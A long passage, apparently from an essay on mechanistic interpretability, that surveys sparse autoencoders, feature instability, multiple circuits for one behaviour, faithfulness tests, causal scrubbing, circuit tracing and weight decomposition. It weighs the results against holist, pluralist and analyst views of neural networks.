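When several features are active, their directions add together. A later unit can measure each feature by taking the dot product of the activations and that feature's direction, as Zou and colleagues did for honesty.

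| Active features | Activations of the two units | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When A is active alone, it reads as 1 and the others as −0.5, so a threshold that sets negative readings to 0 gives the right answer. When A and B are both active, each reads as 0.5, and A's reading is the same as if A were active alone at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel out, leaving the same activations as when none is. The scheme therefore works only if few features are active at the same time. This is a reasonable assumption for language, since most passages have nothing to do with rugby, Albert Einstein or computer code.

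The layer has three parts with separate jobs, but someone who studied its units one at a time could easily conclude that everything in it depends on everything else. The first unit goes up for A and down for both B and C, so it looks polysemantic, like the neuron that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Holding it at zero erases A and reduces the readings for B and C from 1 to 0.75. The parts do interfere with one another, so weak holism is true of this layer, but strong holism is not.

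A separate question is whether a researcher can work out from the activations alone which features produced them. Mathematicians studied this long before language models, and *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) sets out one of their conditions. The spark of a set of directions is the size of the smallest group in which one direction is a weighted sum of the others. If the spark is greater than 2*m*, no two combinations of at most *m* features give the same activations. Any two of the three spokes are independent, but A + B = −C, so the spark is 3. That guarantees a unique answer when one feature is active, because 3 is greater than 2, but not when two are, because 3 is less than 4. For example, A and B at full strength produce the same activations as C at a strength of −1. Forbidding negative strengths removes this particular ambiguity.

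The condition applies only when the researcher already knows the directions. Finding the directions requires stronger assumptions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that they can be found even when features outnumber units, provided, among other conditions, that each data point contains at most a certain number of features. When these conditions fail, finding the directions may be impossible.

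### How a sparse autoencoder looks for features

The most popular tool for finding the directions is the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input, and a sparse one can use only a few of its hidden units at a time. Researchers run a language model on a large amount of text, record the activations at one place in the model, and train the autoencoder on them.

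Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the standard form. An encoder turns the activations *x* into a list of feature strengths *f*, which is usually much longer than *x*, and a decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation of the activations, *x̂*:

*f* = σ(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)

*x̂* = *W*_d *f* + *b*_d

Each *W* is a table of weights and each *b* a list of constants. The rule σ allows no negative strengths and sets most strengths to zero. Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimise

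|*x* − *x̂*|² + λ*S*(*f*).

The first term is the reconstruction error. In the second, *S* measures how active the features are, for example by adding up their strengths, and λ sets how heavily that activity is penalized. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest strengths.

Each learned feature has a detector, which is one row of the encoder and determines when the feature is active. It also has a direction, one column of the decoder, which it adds to the reconstruction. Researchers usually label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most. The label describes a part of the autoencoder, and researchers need further tests to show that the language model uses the same direction.

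An autoencoder that uses the three spokes as both its encoder and decoder directions reproduces (1, 0) perfectly. When A and B are both active, it assigns each a strength of 0.5, and its reconstruction is (0.25, 0.43), half the correct value. So an autoencoder can have reconstruction error even when its directions are exactly right.

### Missing, split and composite features

Researchers once hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find the true features of a model. Leask and colleagues tested whether the features are canonical units, their term for features that form a unique and complete set and can't be divided into simpler ones. They used eight autoencoders for the same 768-activation layer of GPT-2 small.

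| Features in the autoencoder | Features active at a time, on average | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

Each fourfold increase in size removes less error than the one before, and substantial error remains at the largest size. To find out what the smaller autoencoders were missing, Leask and colleagues added features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one. Some made the reconstruction worse because the smaller autoencoder already had similar features, so the same information was counted twice. Others improved it, so they must have carried new information. For example, the autoencoder with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", and the one with 768 had nothing like it. The smaller autoencoder's error rose by 0.59 on text that activated this feature, compared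 with 0.29 for the larger one. A rule based on the angles between directions classified 657 of the 1,536 features as new in this way, so the smaller sets were incomplete.

Larger autoencoders also divide old features more finely, an effect known as feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, became three features in a larger autoencoder, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Such splitting may add useful detail, but Leask and colleagues argue that some of the larger autoencoders' features are composites that sparsity has encouraged. For example, pictures of a single circle, square or triangle in red, green or blue can be described with six features, three for shape and three for colour, with two active for each picture. An autoencoder with room for nine can instead have one feature for each combination,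 such as "blue square", so that only one is active. If training penalises each active feature equally, the nine incur a smaller penalty, although they contain no information that the six lack.

Leask and colleagues looked for composite features by training a second autoencoder, with 2,304 features, on the 49,152 directions of the first. It broke the feature for Albert Einstein down into features for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the components, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. But the components accounted for only 55 percent of the variation in the original directions. Many of the first autoencoder's features are therefore at least partly composite, but they may not be fully reducible to their components.

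Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist at all. They advise researchers to try several sizes and use whichever suits the task.

### What changes from one training run to the next

Researchers choose an autoencoder's size, so it is more worrying if autoencoders of the same size, trained on the same data, learn different features because their weights started at different random values. Paulo and Belrose reported this in 2025, and Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured it feature by feature in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active at a time. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a direction within about 45 degrees of it. Two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart, so a match this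 close is unlikely to be chance.

About 52 percent of the features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to fragments of words, punctuation or capital letters. Removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

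The unstable features were less arbitrary as a group than individually. They occupied a smaller region of the activation space than the stable features did, and the main directions of that region in one run described the unstable features of another run nearly as well. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the runs find the same subspace, such as a plane within a larger space, but choose different axes for it. Many pairs of axes can describe the same plane equally well. They built artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane. Autoencoders found the 80 ordinary features in nearly every run, but the 20 in the plane reappeared with a probability of about a quarter.

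This is good evidence that shared subspaces can produce unstable features, but, as Gerasimov and colleagues say, it doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way. The region is also large, with an effective number of dimensions about 60 percent of the total, so two such regions would overlap quite a bit by chance.

The amount of instability also depends on the method. In an older type of autoencoder, which uses the sparsity penalty instead of keeping the 64 largest strengths, only 0.3 percent of features were unstable. The tradeoff was a worse reconstruction, which explained 83 percent of the variation in the activations instead of 89.

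In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) try to improve the method, partly by letting the encoder correct its output over several steps. In the three-spoke example, where the reconstruction of A and B is only half as long as it should be, such an encoder could go on to encode what was missing. If it still allowed no negative strengths, the strengths would rise from 0.5 to 0.75, then to 0.88, and would reach 0.97 after five steps.

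They tried this on artificial data made from 4,096 known features, so the results could be checked against the correct answer. When two runs of a standard autoencoder were given the same input, the features they used overlapped by only 11 percent. With all the improvements, the overlap was 99.7 percent. On activations from the language model Pythia-160M, the standard autoencoder's runs overlapped by 40 percent. Allowing negative strengths alone raised this to 63 percent, but the full set of improvements lowered it to 38 percent.

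Nelson and colleagues blame the remaining instability on the difficulty of training the better encoder. They may be right, but the same numbers would also appear if real activations had no unique sparse description. Nelson and colleagues also prove that two autoencoders with identical directions can assign different strengths to those directions.

### Many circuits for the same behaviour

The same problem arises for circuits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, returned to exclusive-or, which has four possible inputs, and trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each. The network was small enough for them to test every possible subnetwork by itself, and 85 of these computed exclusive-or perfectly. For each of the 85, they then looked for every way of labelling the units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that was consistent with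 the activations. They found 535.8 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations of the network.

Many of the labels researchers give to units depend on where they set the cut-off for "on". Suppose a unit's activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 0.5 when one is on, and 1 when both are. The unit is an OR gate if the cut-off is 0.25 and an AND gate if it is 0.75. Both labels fit, and the choice between them affects how a researcher explains what later units do.

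Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where each might be running. Researchers usually test this by running the network on two inputs, copying the activations that supposedly hold some intermediate result from one run to the other, and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in 159 places altogether. In larger networks, with five units per hidden layer instead of two, the median number of explanations of the first kind rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when a network had to learn several logic gates at once, presumably because it had less spare capacity.

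Méloux and colleagues call these explanations incompatible because they have the same purpose and level of detail but describe different algorithms or place them in different parts of the network. But the totals probably overstate the disagreement. Two of the 85 subnetworks may differ only by a connection that has no effect. Also, the ambiguous unit's output, described above, indicates how many inputs are on, so the unit is neither an AND gate nor an OR gate, but the rule that every unit must be a logic gate excludes that description.

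In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for a language model. They searched GPT-2 for small subnetworks that could complete sentences like the one about Mary and John with every other connection set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two subnetworks had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, but both were right 100 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues conclude that no circuit should be called *the* mechanism for a task. They favour a more distributed view of computation, but accept that the circuits researchers find are meaningful and affect the output.

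If these were two complete and independent mechanisms, deleting one should leave the other working, as with max(*a*, *b*). Yet when Chen and colleagues deleted either subnetwork from the model, accuracy fell to about 46 percent, roughly chance. Each subnetwork can do the task when the rest of the model is disabled, but the model normally runs with all its parts active. Their search also favored subnetworks whose removal hurt performance. The experiment shows that more than one circuit can meet current standards for a good circuit, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-2 does the task in two separate ways.

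In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits that look different also work differently. They gave five Pythia models a simple copying task, in which the model sees A B C D and later A B C, and has to continue with D. They used five samples of words, four from frequency bands ranging from rare to common and one mixed, and extracted three circuits for each model and sample, 75 in all. The circuits for rare and common words had noticeably different connections, which alone might suggest that the models copy rare words by a different method.

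But a circuit found with one band usually worked on the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance, and activations from one band could replace those from another. To show that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In six of these, deleting components confirmed that the rules relied on different parts, and the tests detected the difference. The researchers conclude that much of the variety among circuits comes from the extraction procedure, which must choose among interchangeable connections.

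Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of treating two mechanisms as one. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares 136 pairs of variants of the same task across three models. A circuit found on one variant often failed on the other, and for some variants of the Mary-and-John task, each variant's circuit failed on the other in all three models. Even unrelated tasks appear to share a mechanism if researchers choose very coarse parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits for different tasks overlap heavily when the parts are whole components, because the circuits mostly contain the same layers of neurons.

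### Fitting any algorithm to any network

The transplant test usually relies on an alignment map, which converts a layer's activations into a new list of numbers. Researchers swap some of those numbers and convert the result back. Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this restriction, and under fairly mild assumptions, for any algorithm and any network that perform the same task, some map makes the algorithm fit the network.

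Two of the assumptions help explain this. Each layer must keep all the information about the input, and every possible output must result from some pattern of activations in that layer. A sufficiently complicated map can then do the computation attributed to the network, by recovering the input from the activations, calculating what the algorithm would do, and selecting activations that produce the desired output.

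Sutter and colleagues also found this in practice with Pythia models. They tested a simple algorithm that checks the order of the names in the Mary-and-John task. With a complicated map, the algorithm fitted untrained models with random weights 100 percent of the time, although these models can't do the task.

The theorem shows only that such a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Allowing only linear maps avoids the trivial result, but there is growing evidence that networks store some features non-linearly, and a linear map would miss those. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a map to allow.

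In their experiments on a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, a complicated map fitted equally well before, during and after training, while linear maps came close to a perfect fit only once the model had learned the task. How well an algorithm fits is therefore poor evidence by itself. It is better evidence if a simple map is enough and the same kind of map fails on an untrained network.

### Comparing explanations without writing them down

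In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to tell whether two models work the same way without first explaining how either works. They consider two explanations equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

To apply it, they make variants of each model by altering components that don't affect the task. They then compare hidden activations, counting two models as similar if a linear map can turn one's activations into the other's. The score is 0 if each model is always closer to its own variants than to the other model, and 1 if it is closer to them only half the time, as expected if being a variant makes no difference.

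For a test with known answers, Sun and Toneva designed six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two count. They made 100 transformers for each algorithm. Scores were high between models with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between models with different sorting algorithms, and averaged only 0.01 between sorting and counting models. On the Mary-and-John task, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier work that found different circuits in the two families.

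The method could save a lot of work, because an explanation of a small model would carry over to a large one with the same mechanism. But it compares models, so it doesn't settle which of the 45,543 explanations of a single exclusive-or network is right. Using it also requires knowing which components are safe to alter, and in the language models Sun and Toneva took this from circuits that others had found. If a task has many equally good circuits, the choice of which components to alter is uncertain.

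### What to conclude when the parts vary

Nelson and colleagues built artificial data from known features, and the standard autoencoder still gave different results each time. This weakens the holist argument that parts which change with the random starting weights, or with the settings of a search, were never in the network. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on both a trained GPT-2 and one with random weights. Automatic labelling produced plausible descriptions of the features even for the random model, but hardly any of those features were stable across runs, compared with about half for the trained model. Training must therefore have put something in the network for separate runs to find.

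Pluralists hold that there are several valid ways to divide a network into parts. Leask and colleagues' advice on choosing a size fits this view, as does Wittgenstein's point about the parts of a chair. Méloux and colleagues mention a harder case from physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Pluralism is easier to accept when one description translates into another, as "blue square" translates into "blue" and "square", than when two explanations disagree about whether the same unit computes AND or OR.

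Most analysts would rather blame the method. Nelson and colleagues write that if two autoencoders suggest different mechanisms, "they surely cannot both be correct". They could both be correct if the mechanisms differ only in their choice of axes. Still, the assumption is a sensible one to work from, because it leads researchers to look for an experiment where the two explanations predict different results.

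A researcher can easily test the ambiguous unit by holding it at 0.5 and seeing whether the later units respond as they do when it is at 1, as they do when it is at 0, or somewhere in between. If they respond as they do at 1, the OR interpretation was right and the method that also allowed AND was too permissive. If two explanations predict the same result for every intervention anyone can devise, they are probably one explanation in two notations, and the pluralist is right. The holist needs a stronger result, that no division of the network, including divisions into subspaces, predicts the effects of interventions on new inputs any better than the same procedure does for an untrained network.

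Nobody has found that result for a trained language model, and the evidence so far points against it. For circuits, Makou and colleagues' tests support the analyst, at least on simple tasks. For features, it is still unclear whether the analyst or the pluralist is right. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained their autoencoders on up to ten billion word fragments, the unstable share levelled off at about 8 percent instead of falling to zero, so more data alone won't remove it. If a better method removes it, the analyst was right about those features. If good methods keep finding the same subspaces but different axes, with no difference in what they predict, then the subspace is the real part and the axes are the researcher's choice.

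## Whether the parts add back up to the behaviour

Researchers can check the parts they have found in a network by putting them back together. If those parts produce the behaviour, they should reproduce it with everything else switched off. Helmholtz's account of the ear failed this test, and Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition largely passed it. Language models are harder to test because researchers can rarely write a formula for each part. Instead, they usually keep the parts they have identified, neutralise the rest of the model, and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

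### Twenty-six heads that find the right name

The best-known attempt is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It traced this ability to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and sorted them into seven classes. Together, the heads find the names, rule out the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

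| Heads | What they do |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and signal where |
| Previous token heads | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came just before it |
| Induction heads | Use that record to signal the same repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
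| Name mover heads | Copy the name they attend to, which is now usually "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy names if the name movers are missing |

They found these heads by working backwards from the output. To learn what one head passes to another, they replaced the signal on that path alone with the signal from a different sentence, and measured the change in Mary's lead over John. For example, the heads that detect the repetition might pass on the name "John" or the position of the first "John". Replacing their signals with ones for a different position reduced Mary's lead by at least 88 percent of the reduction caused by disrupting the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but keeping the position had less than 8 percent of the effect of that disruption. So these heads mostly pass on the position.

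### Faithful, complete and minimal

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging whether the 26 heads were the right ones. Let *M* be the whole model, *C* the circuit, and *F* the average lead of the right name over the wrong one. To run the circuit alone, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This erases which names occurred but keeps other information, such as the fact that there was a name.

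A circuit is faithful if it does about as well as the model, so that

|*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)|

is small. It is complete if the two also stay alike under damage. For every set *K* of heads in the circuit,

|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

should be small. It is minimal if no head is superfluous, which means that for every head there is some set *K* such that removing the head as well as *K* makes a large difference to the circuit.

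Faithfulness alone is not enough. For example, suppose the network that outputs max(*a*, *b*), with both inputs at 1, also contains a part *c* that does nothing.

| Proposed circuit | Output of the circuit alone | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | yes | no | yes |
| *a* and *b* | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| *a*, *b* and *c* | 1 | yes | yes | no |

The circuit containing only *a* is incomplete because removing *a* reduces the circuit's output to 0 but leaves the whole network's output at 1. In the circuit with both inputs, *b* counts as necessary because removing it changes the output once *a* has been removed, even though removing *b* alone changes nothing.

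GPT-2 small gave the right name an average lead of 3.56, and the circuit fell short by 0.46, so it recovered 87 percent. Every head in the circuit made a difference of at least 1 percent of that lead in some condition. The circuit did worse on completeness, which requires it to behave like the full model when the same heads are knocked out of both. Its 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues first tried knocking out random sets and whole classes of heads, and the circuit and the model stayed close. Then they built sets one head at a time, always choosing the head that most widened the gap between the two, and reached a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the original lead. These sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

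A smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads fell short by only 0.1, a better faithfulness score than the full circuit's. But it omitted heads that Wang and colleagues knew to be involved, and random damage was enough to show that it was incomplete. Leaving out heads that work against the right answer can make a circuit look more faithful.

The 26 heads were also not enough to reproduce the behaviour on their own. Wang and colleagues left all the layers of neurons in place, and when they removed every such layer after the first, the model could no longer do the task. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that the circuit is a set of connections, but Wang and colleagues tested it by ablating whole heads. Their test leaves every connection between heads in the circuit working, including any that the circuit excludes. Choices like this change the score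 a great deal, so the 87 percent depends on the test as well as the circuit.

The analysis did lead to a prediction. If the model finds "Mary" by ruling out the repeated name, it should have trouble when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift. The model then gave the wrong name the higher probability 23 percent of the time, up from less than 1 percent. An extra sentence about John instead of Mary did not have this effect. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these passages without the circuit, and that they do not fully know what the heads do in them.

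### Swapping what should not matter

Ablation tests whether a set of parts is enough to produce the behaviour, but not researchers' claims about what each part computes. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced causal scrubbing, which tests those claims in three steps.

1. Write the explanation as a diagram of what each part computes and which other parts it uses, and match the diagram to the network.
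2. Run the network, but replace each part's activity with its activity on another input for which, according to the diagram, it would compute the same thing. For parts the diagram leaves out, use any input at all.
3. Measure how much worse the network does.

If the explanation is right, these replacements should make no difference. For example, if the duplicate token heads signal only a position, their activity for "When Anna and Peter went to the park, Peter" should work just as well in the sentence about Mary and John, since the repeated name is in the same place. If the output gets worse, the heads must also pass on something else. Wang and colleagues' comparison of names and positions tested one link in this way, and causal scrubbing tests all the links at once. Chan and colleagues used it to refine their accounts of how a small language model continues repeated sequences and how another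 network checks whether parentheses balance.

Geiger (2025) treats circuit analysis, causal scrubbing and several related methods as forms of causal abstraction, in which a simple causal model represents a complicated one. This framework allows for degrees of faithfulness, which suits the results so far, since no explanation of a language model has scored 100 percent on a demanding test.

Causal scrubbing usually averages over random replacements, and the average can look good even if a few combinations do great damage. This weakness matters for the dispute with holists. Wang and colleagues' circuit had also looked complete when they tested random sets of heads, but not when they searched for harmful sets.

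### A replacement model and its error terms

Another kind of synthesis replaces parts that people can't interpret with parts they can. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic replaced the layers of neurons in an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder uses only a few features at a time, but it learns to predict a layer's output from that layer's input instead of reproducing its own input. In the cross-layer version, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of later layers.

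According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of notes on the paper, the largest replacement model's top prediction for the next word fragment matched the original model's on 50 percent of prompts. That is impressive for a model rebuilt from readable features, but the replacement would be a poor substitute for the original.

To study a particular prompt, researchers therefore use a local replacement model. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains that this model adds the transcoder's errors back in. If a layer of neurons outputs 10 and the transcoder predicts 8, an error term supplies the missing 2. The researchers also fix the attention patterns at their values from the original run, which makes the connections between features linear. They can then calculate how much each feature contributes to every later one and draw the result as an attribution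 graph, which runs from the words of the prompt, through features and error terms, to the output.

The local model's output matches the original's exactly, but this is no evidence for the analysis, because the error terms would produce the same match even if the transcoder always predicted 0. The analysis should be judged by how much of the influence on the output runs through features that someone can interpret. Because the attention patterns are held fixed, the graph can also show that information moved from one word to another without explaining why the heads attended where they did.

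A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers had tried. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps. Other researchers have since applied the method more widely, and *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) reports tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

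### Dividing the weights themselves

A transcoder may compute the same outputs as the network it replaces in a different way. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed avoiding this by splitting the network's own weights into parts that add up to the original weights. They imagine a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers. A single direction in the space of all the weights could still carry that fact, and removing that direction would change the network's answers about the sky but not its other answers. Their method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks.

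Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the idea to a small language model. They write each table of weights *W* as

*W* = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each product is a rank-one piece of the weight table. It takes the dot product of its input with one direction, *v*, multiplies another direction, *u*, by the result, and adds this to the output. There can be more pieces than the table has rows or columns, so the method can find mechanisms in superposition. The remainder, Δ, is the part of the table that the pieces don't capture.

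Training shapes the pieces to meet four requirements. They must add up to the original weights, which Δ guarantees, though training also keeps Δ small. Few of them should be necessary for any one input. Each should be simple, so Bushnaq and colleagues limit the pieces to rank one and add a penalty that encourages the method to split a piece with two unrelated jobs. Finally, the model's output should hardly change when they partly or fully remove any combination of the pieces that an input doesn't need.

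A second network, trained along with the pieces, predicts how necessary each piece is for each word fragment, on a scale from 0 to 1. A piece rated 1 must stay. A piece rated 0 can be set to any strength from zero to full, and the output should stay about the same. Because nobody can test every combination, Bushnaq and colleagues train the pieces against both random removals and an adversary, a procedure that adjusts the removals step by step to disrupt the output as much as it can.

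### Why the adversary matters

The two-weight memory illustrates the adversary's purpose. Its weights (3, 1) give 4 for the pattern *a* = (1, 1) and 2 for *b* = (1, −1). They are the sum of two pieces, (2, 2) for *a* and (1, −1) for *b*.

A bogus division into (4, 0), (2, 0) and (−3, 1) also adds up to (3, 1). The first piece alone gives 4 for *a*, and the second alone gives 2 for *b*, so someone who tested only the supposedly necessary piece for each pattern would get both answers right. But anyone could invent these pieces without looking inside the network, because the first two each encode one answer and the third makes the total (3, 1). The table shows what happens for *a* when some of the supposedly unnecessary pieces remain.

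| Division | Pieces left in place | Answer to *a* |
|---|---|---|
| One piece per memory | (2, 2) | 4 |
| One piece per memory | (2, 2) and (1, −1) | 4 |
| Bogus | (4, 0) | 4 |
| Bogus | (4, 0) and (2, 0) | 6 |
| Bogus | (4, 0) and (−3, 1) | 2 |
| Bogus | all three | 4 |

The genuine piece produces the right answer however strong the other one is, but the bogus piece produces it only when both of the others are absent or both are present.

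Bushnaq and colleagues give a general version of this argument. An analyst could invent a separate piece for every training example and reproduce all the outputs perfectly, but the pieces would amount to a lookup table and reveal nothing about the network. Holists who suspect analysts of inventing their parts are worried about this kind of decomposition. Removing all the unused pieces together can't detect it, but testing every combination can, because an invented piece interferes with the network's response to inputs for which it is supposedly unused.

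The requirement also allows local explanations to add up to a larger one. If one set of pieces explains how a model closes brackets and another explains how it chooses pronouns, a model that keeps both sets should still do both tasks. Without the requirement, each explanation might hold only when the other's pieces are missing.

### How well the pieces rebuild a model

Bushnaq and colleagues' model has four layers and 67 million parameters. They divided 24 of its weight tables, leaving out the ones that convert words to activations and back, and allowed the method up to 38,912 pieces. It used 9,972. Processing each word fragment required an average of 205 of these, or about 2 percent.

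The table shows how well various combinations predict text. The last column shows what fraction of its training the original model needed to do equally well.

| What remains in the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| The original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| The necessary pieces, and random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| The necessary pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |

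An increase in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 means that the model typically gives the correct next fragment about four fifths of the probability it gave before. So 2 percent of the pieces in use account for most of the model's performance on any one fragment, but the shortfall is as large as the improvement made over most of the training. Both can be true because a language model learns a great deal early on and then improves slowly.

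The adversary does far more harm. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the harm by the divergence between the damaged model's predictions and the original's, which is 0 if they are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after the adversary had taken 20 steps to find harmful removals, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40 after 320. A model that gave every fragment in its vocabulary the same probability would score at most about 10.8. Removing only pieces the method had classed as unnecessary can therefore make the model's predictions much worse than uniform ones.

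Two other results support the view that the pieces belong to the network. A larger dictionary usually yields more features with sparse autoencoders, but when Bushnaq and colleagues gave their method between half and four times the original number of pieces, it still used between 6,500 and 7,000, by a somewhat stricter count than the one above. The pieces also cross the boundaries between the architecture's components. In the second layer, one pair of pieces makes several attention heads attend to the preceding fragments, and when the researchers removed one member of the pair, attention to recent text fell sharply. A researcher who treated heads as the parts would have found this one job spread over several of them, and might have called it holistic.

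### Six pieces or a hundred and fifty

Given the text "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" as the next word with probability 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched in two ways for the pieces of the model responsible for this prediction. The first search required only that the chosen pieces predict "her" with all the others removed, and six were enough. The second also required the prediction to hold when harmful subsets of the other pieces were removed, and it kept 150.

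| Pieces kept | Everything else removed | Random removals | Harmful removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six pieces form two easily described pathways. Four of them detect that a princess is female and carry this information to the next word through an attention layer. The other two detect the verb "lost" and suggest that a pronoun may follow. Removing the last piece of the first pathway from the whole model changes its top prediction to "his". The same search for "The prince lost" also found six pieces, and running the princess sentence with only those six gives "his". The model may therefore predict the male pronoun by default.

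The six pieces give "her" a much higher probability than the complete model does, which suggests that they explain the model poorly. They omit the pathways that favour other words and the pieces that suppress those pathways. Bushnaq and colleagues think that many published circuits have the same defect, because researchers found them by removing everything else at once. Wang and colleagues' smaller circuit looks like an early case, since it came closer to the model's score by leaving heads out.

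Bushnaq and colleagues do not try to explain all 150 pieces. Of these, 95 also appear at the same positions among the 160 pieces for the prince sentence, so the two sentences share much of their machinery. The large number of pieces gives weak holism some support, because although the piece that carries femaleness has a clear role, how far it raises the probability of "her" depends on many others.

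### Rewriting one piece by hand

Someone who understands a part should be able to change it and predict the result. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this on a part that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and mostly ignores colons elsewhere. They kept the direction it reads and replaced the direction it writes with one that raises the score of "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, with some side effects on other text.

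The researchers compared the hand edit with a conventional method, which trains a small adjustment to the same weights on examples. With ten examples, the trained adjustment damaged the text around emoticons less than the hand edit did, but damaged text in general more. With 947 examples, it did less damage to both. They also say they picked a favourable case, because the model had several pieces devoted almost entirely to emoticons. Still, making this edit by hand required knowing what the piece read and where its output went.

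### What the remaining error allows a holist to say

A holist could point out that the supposedly unused pieces do matter, since an adversary can wreck the model by choosing which of them to remove. Bushnaq and colleagues partly agree, but argue that complete resistance to the adversary is an unrealistic requirement, because when many mechanisms share the same neurons, each inactive one adds a little noise. Suppose 1,000 inactive pieces each add 0.01 or −0.01 to some score, half of them each way. Together they cancel out, but if the adversary removes the 500 negative ones, the rest add up to 5, which could easily change the answer. No single piece was doing anything important, and a researcher would be very unlikely to remove just those 500 by accident.

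To limit this, Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary use the same removals across many passages during evaluation, so that it has to find systematic faults rather than noise peculiar to one sentence. The divergence of 40 arose under this restriction, so it probably reflects some real defects in the division, and they expect better methods to reduce it. They have no firm answer to how much resistance to the adversary is enough, and suggest asking which removals anyone would want to make in practice. That seems reasonable for editing a model, but ruling out rare dangerous behaviour would need a stricter standard, because the inactive pieces, as they put it, "really are *somewhat* involved".

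The synthesis is also incomplete because an attribution graph records how strongly one piece influenced another on a particular input, but not the rule by which it did so. Nobody can calculate the model's output from the graph alone, so the original network is still needed to combine the pieces. Nanda and colleagues went further with their addition network by replacing most of its neurons with formulas.

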